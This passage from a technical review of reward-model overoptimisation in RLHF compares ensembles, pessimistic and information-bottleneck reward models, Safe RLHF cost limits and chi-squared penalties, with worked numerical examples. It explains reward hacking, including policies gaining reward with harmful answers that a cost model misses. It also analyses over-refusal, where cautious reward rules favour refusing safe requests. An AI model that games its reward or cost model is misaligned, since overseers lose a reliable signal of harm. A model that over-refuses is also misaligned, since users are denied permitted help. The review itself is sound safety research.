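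The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when some labels were flipped. Gold reward never fell when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean score and the labels were noisy.

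The win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where the scale's zero lies. With noisy labels and best-of-12,500 sampling, the response chosen by an ensemble had a higher gold reward than the one chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time when the ensemble used the mean score, 58.3% when it used the lowest score and 58.2% when it applied a variance penalty. Nearly all of that advantage came from having several models rather than from the rule for combining their scores. The rule mattered more for PPO with the smallest proxy models, where the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons and the two more cautious rules won 58–59%.

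PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimised under every rule, though less under the cautious ones. A penalty with a weight of only 0.01 stopped overoptimisation under both cautious rules without a notable loss of gold reward, and the result held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward the policy reached. If a KL penalty works mainly as early stopping, a better reward lets the developer stop later.

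The KL distances in these PPO runs aren't comparable with those in other papers. Coste and colleagues estimated them as half the average squared log ratio of the trained and initial policies' probabilities, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. If the log ratio were 10 on every response, this formula would give 50 nats, but the true distance would be 10.

Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little. Picking one good reward model in advance would take less compute, but loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which models would resist overoptimisation, and the model with the highest loss did not overoptimise.

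### Members with different pretraining

The noise in Coste and colleagues' labels was random, whereas people's preferences also contain consistent biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each version five times. With the resulting 25 reward models per size for each task, they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

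All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often gave their highest scores to different responses. When 3-billion-parameter models each scored 16 Reddit summaries, two models with the same pretraining gave the same summary the top score 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining.

Shared pretraining also made errors harder to detect. With best-of-64, the selected summaries had an average reward of 2.88 from the model that selected them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The measured overestimate was therefore less than half as large when the comparison models shared the selector's pretraining. Bai and colleagues' test with two halves of the data probably understated overoptimisation because both of their reward models were pretrained on the same data.

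Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. As judged by a larger T5 reward model, best-of-64 summaries beat the initial policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores, which was usually the best rule or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarisation task.

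Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point and showed the limits of both kinds of ensemble. The table shows the gold reward for a conversational assistant trained with 220-million-parameter reward models, whose scores were again averaged.

| KL penalty, λ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.43** | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | **1.50** | **1.75** |
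| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble's gold reward still peaked and then declined, but the peak was higher and the decline much smaller. With 3-billion-parameter members, gold reward kept rising under both kinds of ensemble, even at the weakest penalty tested. This result may be too favourable, because the gold reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Judgements by PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more of a decline.

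### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several response patterns that every member of an ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers contained them, both when the reward came from the ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and no longer included numbers, because vague sentences are less likely to be wrong.

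A simple extension of the earlier calculation for noisy rewards shows why more members don't solve this. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance τ². Averaging k members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the individual part by k. The fraction of a gain in proxy reward that carries over to gold reward becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2 + \tau^2/k}$$

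where σ² is the variance of gold reward. If σ² = 1 and s² = τ² = 0.5, the fraction is 50% for one model, 62.5% for five and at most 67% for any number. The variance penalty has the same weakness. The expected variance of the members' scores is τ²(k − 1)/k, which doesn't depend on s at all, so an error that all members make equally looks like certainty.

This is most likely to happen far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it on unfamiliar examples, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

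### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory of one and scores every response five times. A developer with a fixed budget may have to use smaller reward models, which Gao and colleagues' results suggest are easier to overoptimise.

Weight averaging avoids most of the extra computation of running an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues introduced it for reward models in 2024 as WARM. The developer fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model and averages each weight across the copies, which gives a single model to run. If the copies differed only in their final linear layer, the averaged model's score would be exactly the mean of their scores. When deeper layers differ too, it only approximates that mean. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own merged reward model, says in its summary of earlier methods that WARM gives more reliable scores on responses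 unlike the training data. But a single averaged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer penalise disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that work on weight averaging used only copies with the same pretraining, which vary less than models pretrained separately.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep a separate score for each ensemble member. The developer freezes one large model and trains a small set of added weights for each member. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 adds about 262,000 weights to the original 16.8 million, or 1.6%. *UMM-RM* reports that LoRA ensembles resisted reward exploitation better than ensembles that share everything except a final linear layer. LoRA ensembles save memory, but the model still has to process each response once per adapter.

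Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated uncertainty from one reward model. They used its last-layer embedding e, the list of numbers that the model computes for a prompt and response just before turning it into a score. The uncertainty is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_j e_j e_j^\top$$

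where the sum runs over the responses in the comparison data, b sets the overall size and c is a small constant that makes M invertible. U is small if the training data contained many similar responses. For example, if the embedding has two features and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, a response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with only the second has an uncertainty of b. Since U measures distance from the training data, it can flag an unfamiliar response even when every member of an ensemble would overrate it.

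In a synthetic test with 7-billion-parameter proxy reward models, this estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen for its similar total size, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes the reward model is wrong in a different way for each response. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, each with an uncertainty of 1, and the uncertainties concern unrelated features. Separate penalties lower the policy's average reward by 1, while the worst single reward function lowers it by only √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

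On 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, AdvPO won 62 comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 40, with the rest tied. It won 86 and lost 61 against PPO with the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, and won 131 and lost 38 against PPO with an ensemble of five LoRA members. A simpler version that used the same uncertainty to penalise each response separately won 67 and lost 54 against ordinary PPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues built the ensembles themselves, so the LoRA ensemble's poor result may partly reflect how they set it up.

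### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

A reward model can also be trained to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an already trained reward model. At each step they used the model to select the best of 64 responses, then lowered its scores for the selected responses relative to its scores for a reference policy's responses. A second term in the training objective kept the model accurate on the original comparisons, so scores could fall only where this didn't reduce that accuracy.

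They argue that a KL penalty is a crude form of caution because it excludes good policies along with bad ones, and that developers can drop it if the reward model is already pessimistic. They tested this in May 2025 with 1-billion-parameter models trained by PPO to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL distance | Win rate without | KL distance |
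|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 nats | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 nats | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Without a penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed badly, but training against the pessimistic one did not, even at 114 nats. The best result without a penalty was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary method with one. This suggests that the penalty can be unnecessary, but not that removing it improves results much on this task.

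The proof by Xu and colleagues also shows only that their method competes with best-of-n policies whose responses are covered by the comparison data. In the experiment, PPO took the policy far beyond best-of-64's KL distance of 3.2 nats. Pessimism still worked there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will elsewhere.

Dropping the KL penalty could be riskier for a policy that has already had safety training, because a reward for good summaries does not reinforce refusals of harmful requests.

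### Removing irrelevant information

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single reward model less likely to learn misleading features such as length. Their model compresses each prompt and response into a short, noisy code, then computes the reward from that code. Training favours accurate predictions of people's choices and penalises the code in proportion to the information it contains, measured as its KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian distribution. The model therefore tends to discard features that contribute little to prediction, but it keeps those that predict people's choices well, even if they have nothing to do with quality.

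In simulations modelled on Coste and colleagues' design, gold reward kept rising when the proxy was a 1.4-billion-parameter InfoRM model, whether or not labels were flipped, while an ordinary proxy of the same size was overoptimised.

The codes can also help detect overoptimisation. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimised policies produced many responses whose codes lay far from those of the initial policy's responses. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), used GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward, and their codes were clearly separate from those of normal responses. A developer could use such a measure to decide when to stop training without needing a gold reward model. But it might miss over-refusal if the initial policy already refuses some requests and the codes for new refusals resemble those for old ones.

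### What do these results show about harmlessness?

These studies provide little direct evidence about harmlessness. Coste and colleagues measured one gold reward on general instructions, Eisenstein and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and Xu and colleagues tested summaries and film reviews. Miao and colleagues list excessive caution as one form of overoptimisation, but their simulations use a single gold reward, and a rise in that reward can't show whether the model refused more safe requests.

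Zhang and colleagues come closer, because their data included attempts to provoke harmful answers. They told human judges to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness and to favour refusals of harmful requests, ideally with an explanation. But the judges saw only the pairs on which GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent or tied, and the paper reports a single win rate across all prompts. AdvPO's 62 wins over PPO could therefore have come from safer replies to dangerous requests, better replies to ordinary ones, or both.

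Separate scores might show that ensemble members trained on the same comparisons share the same gaps on harmful prompts. For example, if all the members learned only from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, they would usually all score the bank robbery plan above a refusal, and every combination rule would then select the plan.

This argument is stronger for biased data than for missing data. Every reward model that accurately predicts the labellers' choices inherits any consistent bias in them. If the data contain no similar examples, the ensemble members have to extrapolate, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with different pretraining often do so differently. The members might then disagree, which a cautious rule can penalise, but the paper's examples of lists and copying show that they don't always disagree.

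The other argument is that a cautious rule may favour refusal. Refusals are short and alike, so reward models trained on many of them should give them similar scores. Answers to sensitive questions vary much more, and the models may disagree about them. In the Linux example, suppose four models give the full explanation 3, 3, 2 and 0 points and all give the refusal 1. The explanation scores higher under the mean (2 to 1) and under a variance penalty with γ = 0.5 (1.25 to 1). The refusal scores higher under the lowest-score rule (1 to 0), and under the variance penalty if γ is above two-thirds.

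The size of this effect depends on how much more the members' scores vary for answers than for refusals. If the scores of five members follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 for the answer and 0.2 for the refusal, using the lowest score therefore lowers the answer's score by an average of 0.93 points more than the refusal's. The refusal would then usually score higher unless people preferred the answer more than 72% of the time.

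On a dangerous prompt, the same bias would help, because it would lower the reward for harmful answers that only some members failed to detect. A cautious ensemble could therefore reduce harmful answers while increasing over-refusal. The bias could also reverse if the comparison data contain very few refusals. The members may then disagree more about a refusal than about an ordinary answer, and the cautious rules would favour answering, even on prompts the policy should refuse.

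## Which other methods protect harmlessness during optimisation?

Developers can also protect harmlessness by changing the objective, the training data or the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Safe RLHF, which scores harm separately and limits it, produced one well-measured result. Few of the experiments measured over-refusal, so it is often unclear how much of a safety gain came from refusing more requests.

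### A separate limit on harm

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a dangerous answer can score well if it is useful enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained two models instead, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or harmful. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

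The Bradley-Terry loss alone would leave the zero of the cost scale arbitrary. Dai and colleagues added terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which gives a limit on cost a definite meaning. They then maximised average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold T. A Lagrangian combines the two aims in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \nu\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - T\big)$$

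Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and the multiplier ν is the penalty per point of cost. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing ν to lower L, so ν rises when average cost is above T and falls when it is below.

In one update, the policy writes responses and both models score them. PPO calculates how far the reward and the cost exceeded its expectations, A_r and A_c, and combines them as

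$$\frac{A_r - \nu A_c}{1+\nu}$$

Suppose a response's reward is 2 points above expectation and its cost is 3 points above. If ν is 1, the result is −0.5, and PPO makes the response less probable. If ν is 0.5, the result is +0.33, and PPO makes it more probable. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\log \nu_{\text{new}} = \log \nu + \eta\,\nu\,(\bar c - T)$$

where c̄ is a running average of the cost and η sets the step size. In the last of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues used T = −3 and η = 0.04 and started ν at 1. From there, an average cost of −1 would raise ν to 1.08, and an average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.92.

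The initial policy, an early open chat model called Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.1% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, the final policy did so for 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final policy 364 Elo points higher than the initial one for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Each round also brought new comparisons, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the current policy, so the gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A comparison with fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, tests the multiplier's effect more directly. In GPT-4's evaluations, very high and very low values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

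Ranking helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped too. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. PPO on the single preferences made the policy more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The main results do not include a refusal rate for safe prompts. Blanket refusal is unlikely because helpfulness improved, but the model could still be refusing more borderline requests.

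A limit on average cost can also allow rare but serious harm. If 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and the other 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which is still below a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

The multiplier can also respond slowly, because its change is proportional to its current value. With η = 0.04, if ν had fallen to 0.1 and average cost then rose to 2 points above the threshold, ν would need more than 100 updates to return to 1.

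### Exploiting the cost model

The cost model is another learned proxy, so a policy can exploit its errors. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for evaluation correctly classified 85.8% of responses as safe or harmful on test data from all three rounds.

The combined objective favours harmful answers that the cost model misses. Consider three possible responses to a dangerous request.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reward − ν × cost |
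|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 4ν |
| Harmful answer, detected | 3 | 4 | 3 − 4ν |
| Harmful answer, missed | 3 | −4 | 3 + 4ν |

The refusal scores higher than the detected harmful answer for any ν above 0.375, but no value of ν makes it score higher than the missed one. Average cost would stay low throughout, so ν would not rise.

Dai and colleagues' main results don't include a plot of learned cost against an independent measure of harm as KL distance grows, and neither do those of the 2025 successor described next. Dai and colleagues' human labels show that harmful output actually fell over three rounds, but not whether it would have risen again with more optimisation.

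### Limits with a statistical guarantee

Safe RLHF can return a policy that breaks its own limit, because it estimates average cost from a sample of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a margin for this uncertainty during training and a test afterwards. The test uses n held-out prompts and accepts the policy only if

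$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \le T$$

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose T is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and s is 5. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. With 400 prompts the left side is 0.12 and the policy fails, but with 4,000 it is −0.10 and the policy passes. If a policy fails, the method returns no policy, and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

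GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts from 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models trained with this method and with Safe RLHF. On helpfulness, the new method won 55 comparisons and lost 30. On harmlessness, it won 46 and lost 29, which is only borderline evidence of a difference. In single runs at five thresholds, both methods met the three looser ones, but Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

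The researchers also repeated the procedure 30 times with a smaller model and never got a policy that broke the limit. All the candidates passed the safety test, so these trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, so a policy that exploits the cost model would pass with high confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the loss terms that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero of the cost scale, so their loss doesn't tie a threshold of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful responses. They acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users' prompts change, for example if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

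### Limits that depend on each other

Safe RLHF relaxes its pressure for harmlessness once average cost is below the limit, but doesn't push the cost back up. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested reward targets that the policy should reach but not exceed. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations using two automatic rewards. One was METEOR, which compares the wording with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality.

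Optimising either reward alone made true quality rise and then fall. A surface fitted to true quality as a function of both rewards had a different peak from the two found separately. How far one reward can usefully rise therefore depends on the level of the other.

A simple formula illustrates this. Let true quality be 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab, where a and b are the two rewards. When one reward is zero, quality peaks with the other at 1. Raising both to 1 gives a quality of only 1, the same as raising one alone. The best point is a = b = 2/3, where quality is 1.33.

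Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the initial one in KL distance while holding each reward at its target. If a reward exceeded its target, its multiplier could become negative and bring it back down. Final quality was higher than with ordinary PPO and more stable when they trained three times as long. Results were worse when they set the targets 10% too high or too low, or at the two rewards' separate peaks instead of their joint peak.

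Such a target could discourage both harmful answers and excessive caution, but neither reward measured safety, so the experiment doesn't test that. The method also needs some access to true quality to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the same approach with a learned reward model. It located the peak several times with a gold model and chose the most conservative estimate.

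### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

As a policy changes, it writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues addressed this with iterated online RLHF. About once a week, they collected comparisons of the newest policies' responses, retrained the reward model and trained new policies. Crowdworkers judged the new policies significantly better, and the new data contained more high-quality responses. A controlled experiment with a fixed amount of data also favoured the iterated method.

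Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If distances add up across rounds and the coefficients α and β stay the same, the total gain in gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

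Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain βd log k more gold reward than a single round, because each round starts again on the steep part of the curve. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, gold reward peaked at 1.08 when d was 4.48. Four rounds over the same distance would give 2.57.

The formula's prediction is probably too optimistic. The formula is wrong very close to the initial policy, so it fails if the rounds are too short. If it held there, adding more rounds would increase the gains without limit. New reward models also may not have the same α and β, since responses may become harder to tell apart as they improve. Even if its assumptions hold, the formula predicts diminishing returns, because going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

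The benefit for harmlessness is less certain. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons came almost entirely from their earliest model, so the weekly updates mainly refreshed the helpfulness data. Fresh comparisons also can't correct a bias that the crowdworkers share, such as a preference for flattery or evasive answers.

### Different prompts and different questions for raters

Bai and colleagues made their policy less overcautious by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The earlier calculation for prompts that a policy can't tell apart shows how this can also lead it to answer harmful prompts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 such prompts are harmful, and refusing gains 1 point on a harmful prompt but loses 0.25 on a safe one. Refusing all of them gains 300 points and loses 175, so training favours refusal. If the developer adds 600 similar safe prompts, refusing still gains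 300 points but loses 325, so training favours answering them all, including the 300 harmful ones.

Adding more helpfulness prompts reduces over-refusal without increasing harm only if they also help the policy recognise dangerous requests. If the policy still can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, it will answer the 300 harmful prompts too.

Another remedy is to ask raters for the best answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues only planned this change, so their results don't measure its effect.

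Dai and colleagues' separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness offer some protection. The cost model, which scores harm, may rate a bare refusal and a refusal that explains the danger similarly, but the reward model, which scores helpfulness, can rate the explanation higher. PPO can then reinforce the better refusal, provided the policy produces one often enough during training.

### Written rules

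A developer can also set part of the reward by explicit rules. The hybrid reward in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* capped the score of an unsafe response at −10. Unlike the penalty weighted by ν in Safe RLHF, this cap applies however helpful the response is, so an answer detected as harmful would score −10 even if it earned 20 points for helpfulness.

The resulting policy refused far fewer prompts than one trained with a safety-only reward, though two judges disagreed about how safe it was. The main weakness is that a learned classifier determines when the rules apply, so a policy can still gain reward by misleading it.

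Chittepu and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, list Mu and colleagues (2024) among those who combined separate helpfulness and safety scores directly. Rules that don't use a learned classifier can fail too. Moskovitz and colleagues' policies overoptimised METEOR, which is a fixed formula.

### Penalising rare responses more heavily

KL distance barely registers some changes that matter for safety. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing it with chi-squared divergence:

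$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

KL distance averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 10,000 times more probable counts as 9.2 in the KL average and 10,000 in the chi-squared average. The table shows both measures when one group of responses becomes more probable and the probabilities of the rest shrink in proportion.

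| Change in probability | KL distance (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

The middle row is the earlier example of a policy that stops refusing half of the harmful requests. Chi-squared also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed errors. In their construction, KL distance shrinks as the exploited responses become rarer, but chi-squared grows from about 100,000 to 10 million across the three rows of the earlier table.

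Wahi's five-output example suggests a smaller benefit when the errors are less extreme. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. When each penalty is set so that the best policy has an average proxy reward of 0.856, that policy's gold reward is 0.62 under KL and 0.67 under chi-squared. Chi-squared hardly helps with proxy B, which overrates the most common output, because the policy can give that output every time with a chi-squared divergence of only 1.

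Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the initial policy's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If ρ is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. The penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

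The idea was tested on RLHF, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. The figures are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. Chi-squared had a slightly higher median, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Chi-squared also gave more consistent results and worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure harmful output or over-refusal separately.

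A chi-squared penalty discourages a policy from moving away from its initial behaviour. If the initial policy reliably refuses dangerous requests, the penalty helps preserve those refusals. But it also discourages skilful replies to dangerous requests if the initial policy rarely gives them, so it suits a policy with good safety training better than one that still needs it.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as its individual choices, because small changes in each choice can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on individual choices failed to improve on the initial policy, whereas penalties on the situations reached improved on it substantially.

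### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A 2026 extension prepares for every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. With all rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the initial policy, and with P as the policy's average proxy reward, they maximise

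$$\rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

The formula can be understood by splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The change in the policy, χ², splits the same way into P², which raises the proxy, and χ² − P², which in the worst case only lowers true reward. With the previous figures, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 instead of 0.375.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five test environments, and gave more consistent results when they varied the correlation. The developer still has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. The formula also can't limit the damage from responses that the initial policy never gives, because the correlation contains no information about them.

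Both guarantees concern average reward, which can improve while harmlessness gets worse. Suppose the proxy and true reward agree except on harmful answers, which the proxy overrates by 3 standard deviations. If these make up 0.1% of the initial policy's responses, the correlation is still about 0.995. If optimisation raises their share to 5%, the average proxy reward exceeds the average true reward by only about 0.15 standard deviations. A modest improvement in ordinary answers would outweigh that, and the guarantee would hold even though harmful answers had become 50 times as common.

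## How can both peaks be measured in one training run?

A small team can look for both peaks by saving checkpoints throughout a run and giving each one separate scores for quality, harmful answers and over-refusal. The main difficulties are finding enough harmful prompts and repeating the run often enough to rule out chance.

### When to save checkpoints

Checkpoints should be roughly evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL distance. Thirteen checkpoints spaced 0.5 apart in d cover 0 to 36 nats, with the first four at 0, 0.25, 1 and 2.25 nats. Even spacing in KL distance would put the second checkpoint at 3 nats and miss much of the early rise.

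In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to training steps, so saving checkpoints at regular intervals should give about the right spacing. With a penalty, d levels off. In that case, the team can save more checkpoints than it needs, estimate the KL distance of each and keep those closest to the planned values.

A few extra checkpoints near the start are worthwhile because refusals can disappear early. In the earlier example, the policy stopped refusing half of the harmful prompts at an average KL of 0.08 nats (d = 0.28), before the second regular checkpoint.

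### Estimating KL distance from samples

The simplest method is to have the checkpoint write N responses and average their log ratios:

$$\hat K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. It estimates the KL distance correctly on average, but it is noisy and can even be negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using more of what the models compute. At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, so the exact KL distance between those two distributions can replace the log ratio of the one token that the policy happened to choose:

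$$\hat K_{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

Here y_{i,<t} is the part of response i before token t. This estimate is also right on average, is never negative, and never has higher variance than the simple method. When Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using this estimate instead of the simple one reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 nats on an estimate of 6.76, so about half as many responses would give the same precision.

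Many software libraries use a third estimator, proposed by John Schulman, which averages r − 1 − log r, where r = π₀/π. It is also never negative, but in the film-review test it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Safety measurements could easily have the same problem. Suppose a policy that refused 99% of harmful prompts now refuses 0.1%, and nothing else about its responses has changed. The true KL distance on those prompts is 4.59 nats. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 responses contains no refusals, and Schulman's estimator then gives 3.61. A single refusal in the sample raises the estimate to 13.4. The simple method gives 4.60 and 4.49 in these two cases.

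The responses must be fresh samples from the checkpoint. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which implements Schulman's estimator, tokens from any other source do not give an estimate of KL distance. Sampling at a low temperature or discarding unlikely tokens causes the same problem because it changes the distribution the responses come from.

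A KL penalty can fail even when KL distance is measured correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if developers add the simple log-ratio estimate directly to the training loss, its average effect on the policy is zero. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as in the penalty described earlier, works as intended. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also describes a common implementation that doesn't enforce the penalty at all. The team should therefore plot the measured KL distance rather than infer it from the penalty's strength.

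### Nats per response, nats per token and types of prompt

Some papers report KL distance per token, which can hide changes in response length. If responses double in length while KL distance per token stays the same, KL distance per response doubles.

Multiplying the average KL per token by the average response length doesn't always give the average KL per response. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* averages over the tokens in each response first and then over responses. Suppose one response is a 20-token refusal at 0.2 nats per token and the other is a 400-token answer at 0.01. Each response has a total KL of 4 nats, so the average per response is also 4. But the paper's method gives an average of 0.105 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 210 tokens gives about 22 nats. Safety tests produce this mixture of short refusals and long answers,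 so it is safer to sum the KL over the tokens in each response before averaging across responses.

The team should also report KL distance separately for harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts, because the overall average can hide a large change on a small group of prompts. All the scores come from the same checkpoints, so the order of the peaks doesn't depend on which KL distance is on the horizontal axis, as long as each distance keeps rising during training.

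### What to score, and with which tests

| Score | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Ordinary requests | Independent gold reward model |
| Harmful output | Harmful requests | Safety classifier |
| Over-refusal | Safe requests that look harmful | Refusal classifier |
| Proxy reward | All of these | The reward model used in training |

A safety classifier can't also measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, correctly labels the refusal of a safe prompt as safe content. The paper instead searches for typical refusal phrases, a method that closely matched human judgements in an earlier study. But this search could miss evasive answers such as the therapy advice from Anthropic's early policies, so the team should read some responses too. For responses to harmful prompts, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses Llama Guard to score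 unsafe content and WildGuard to score refusal.

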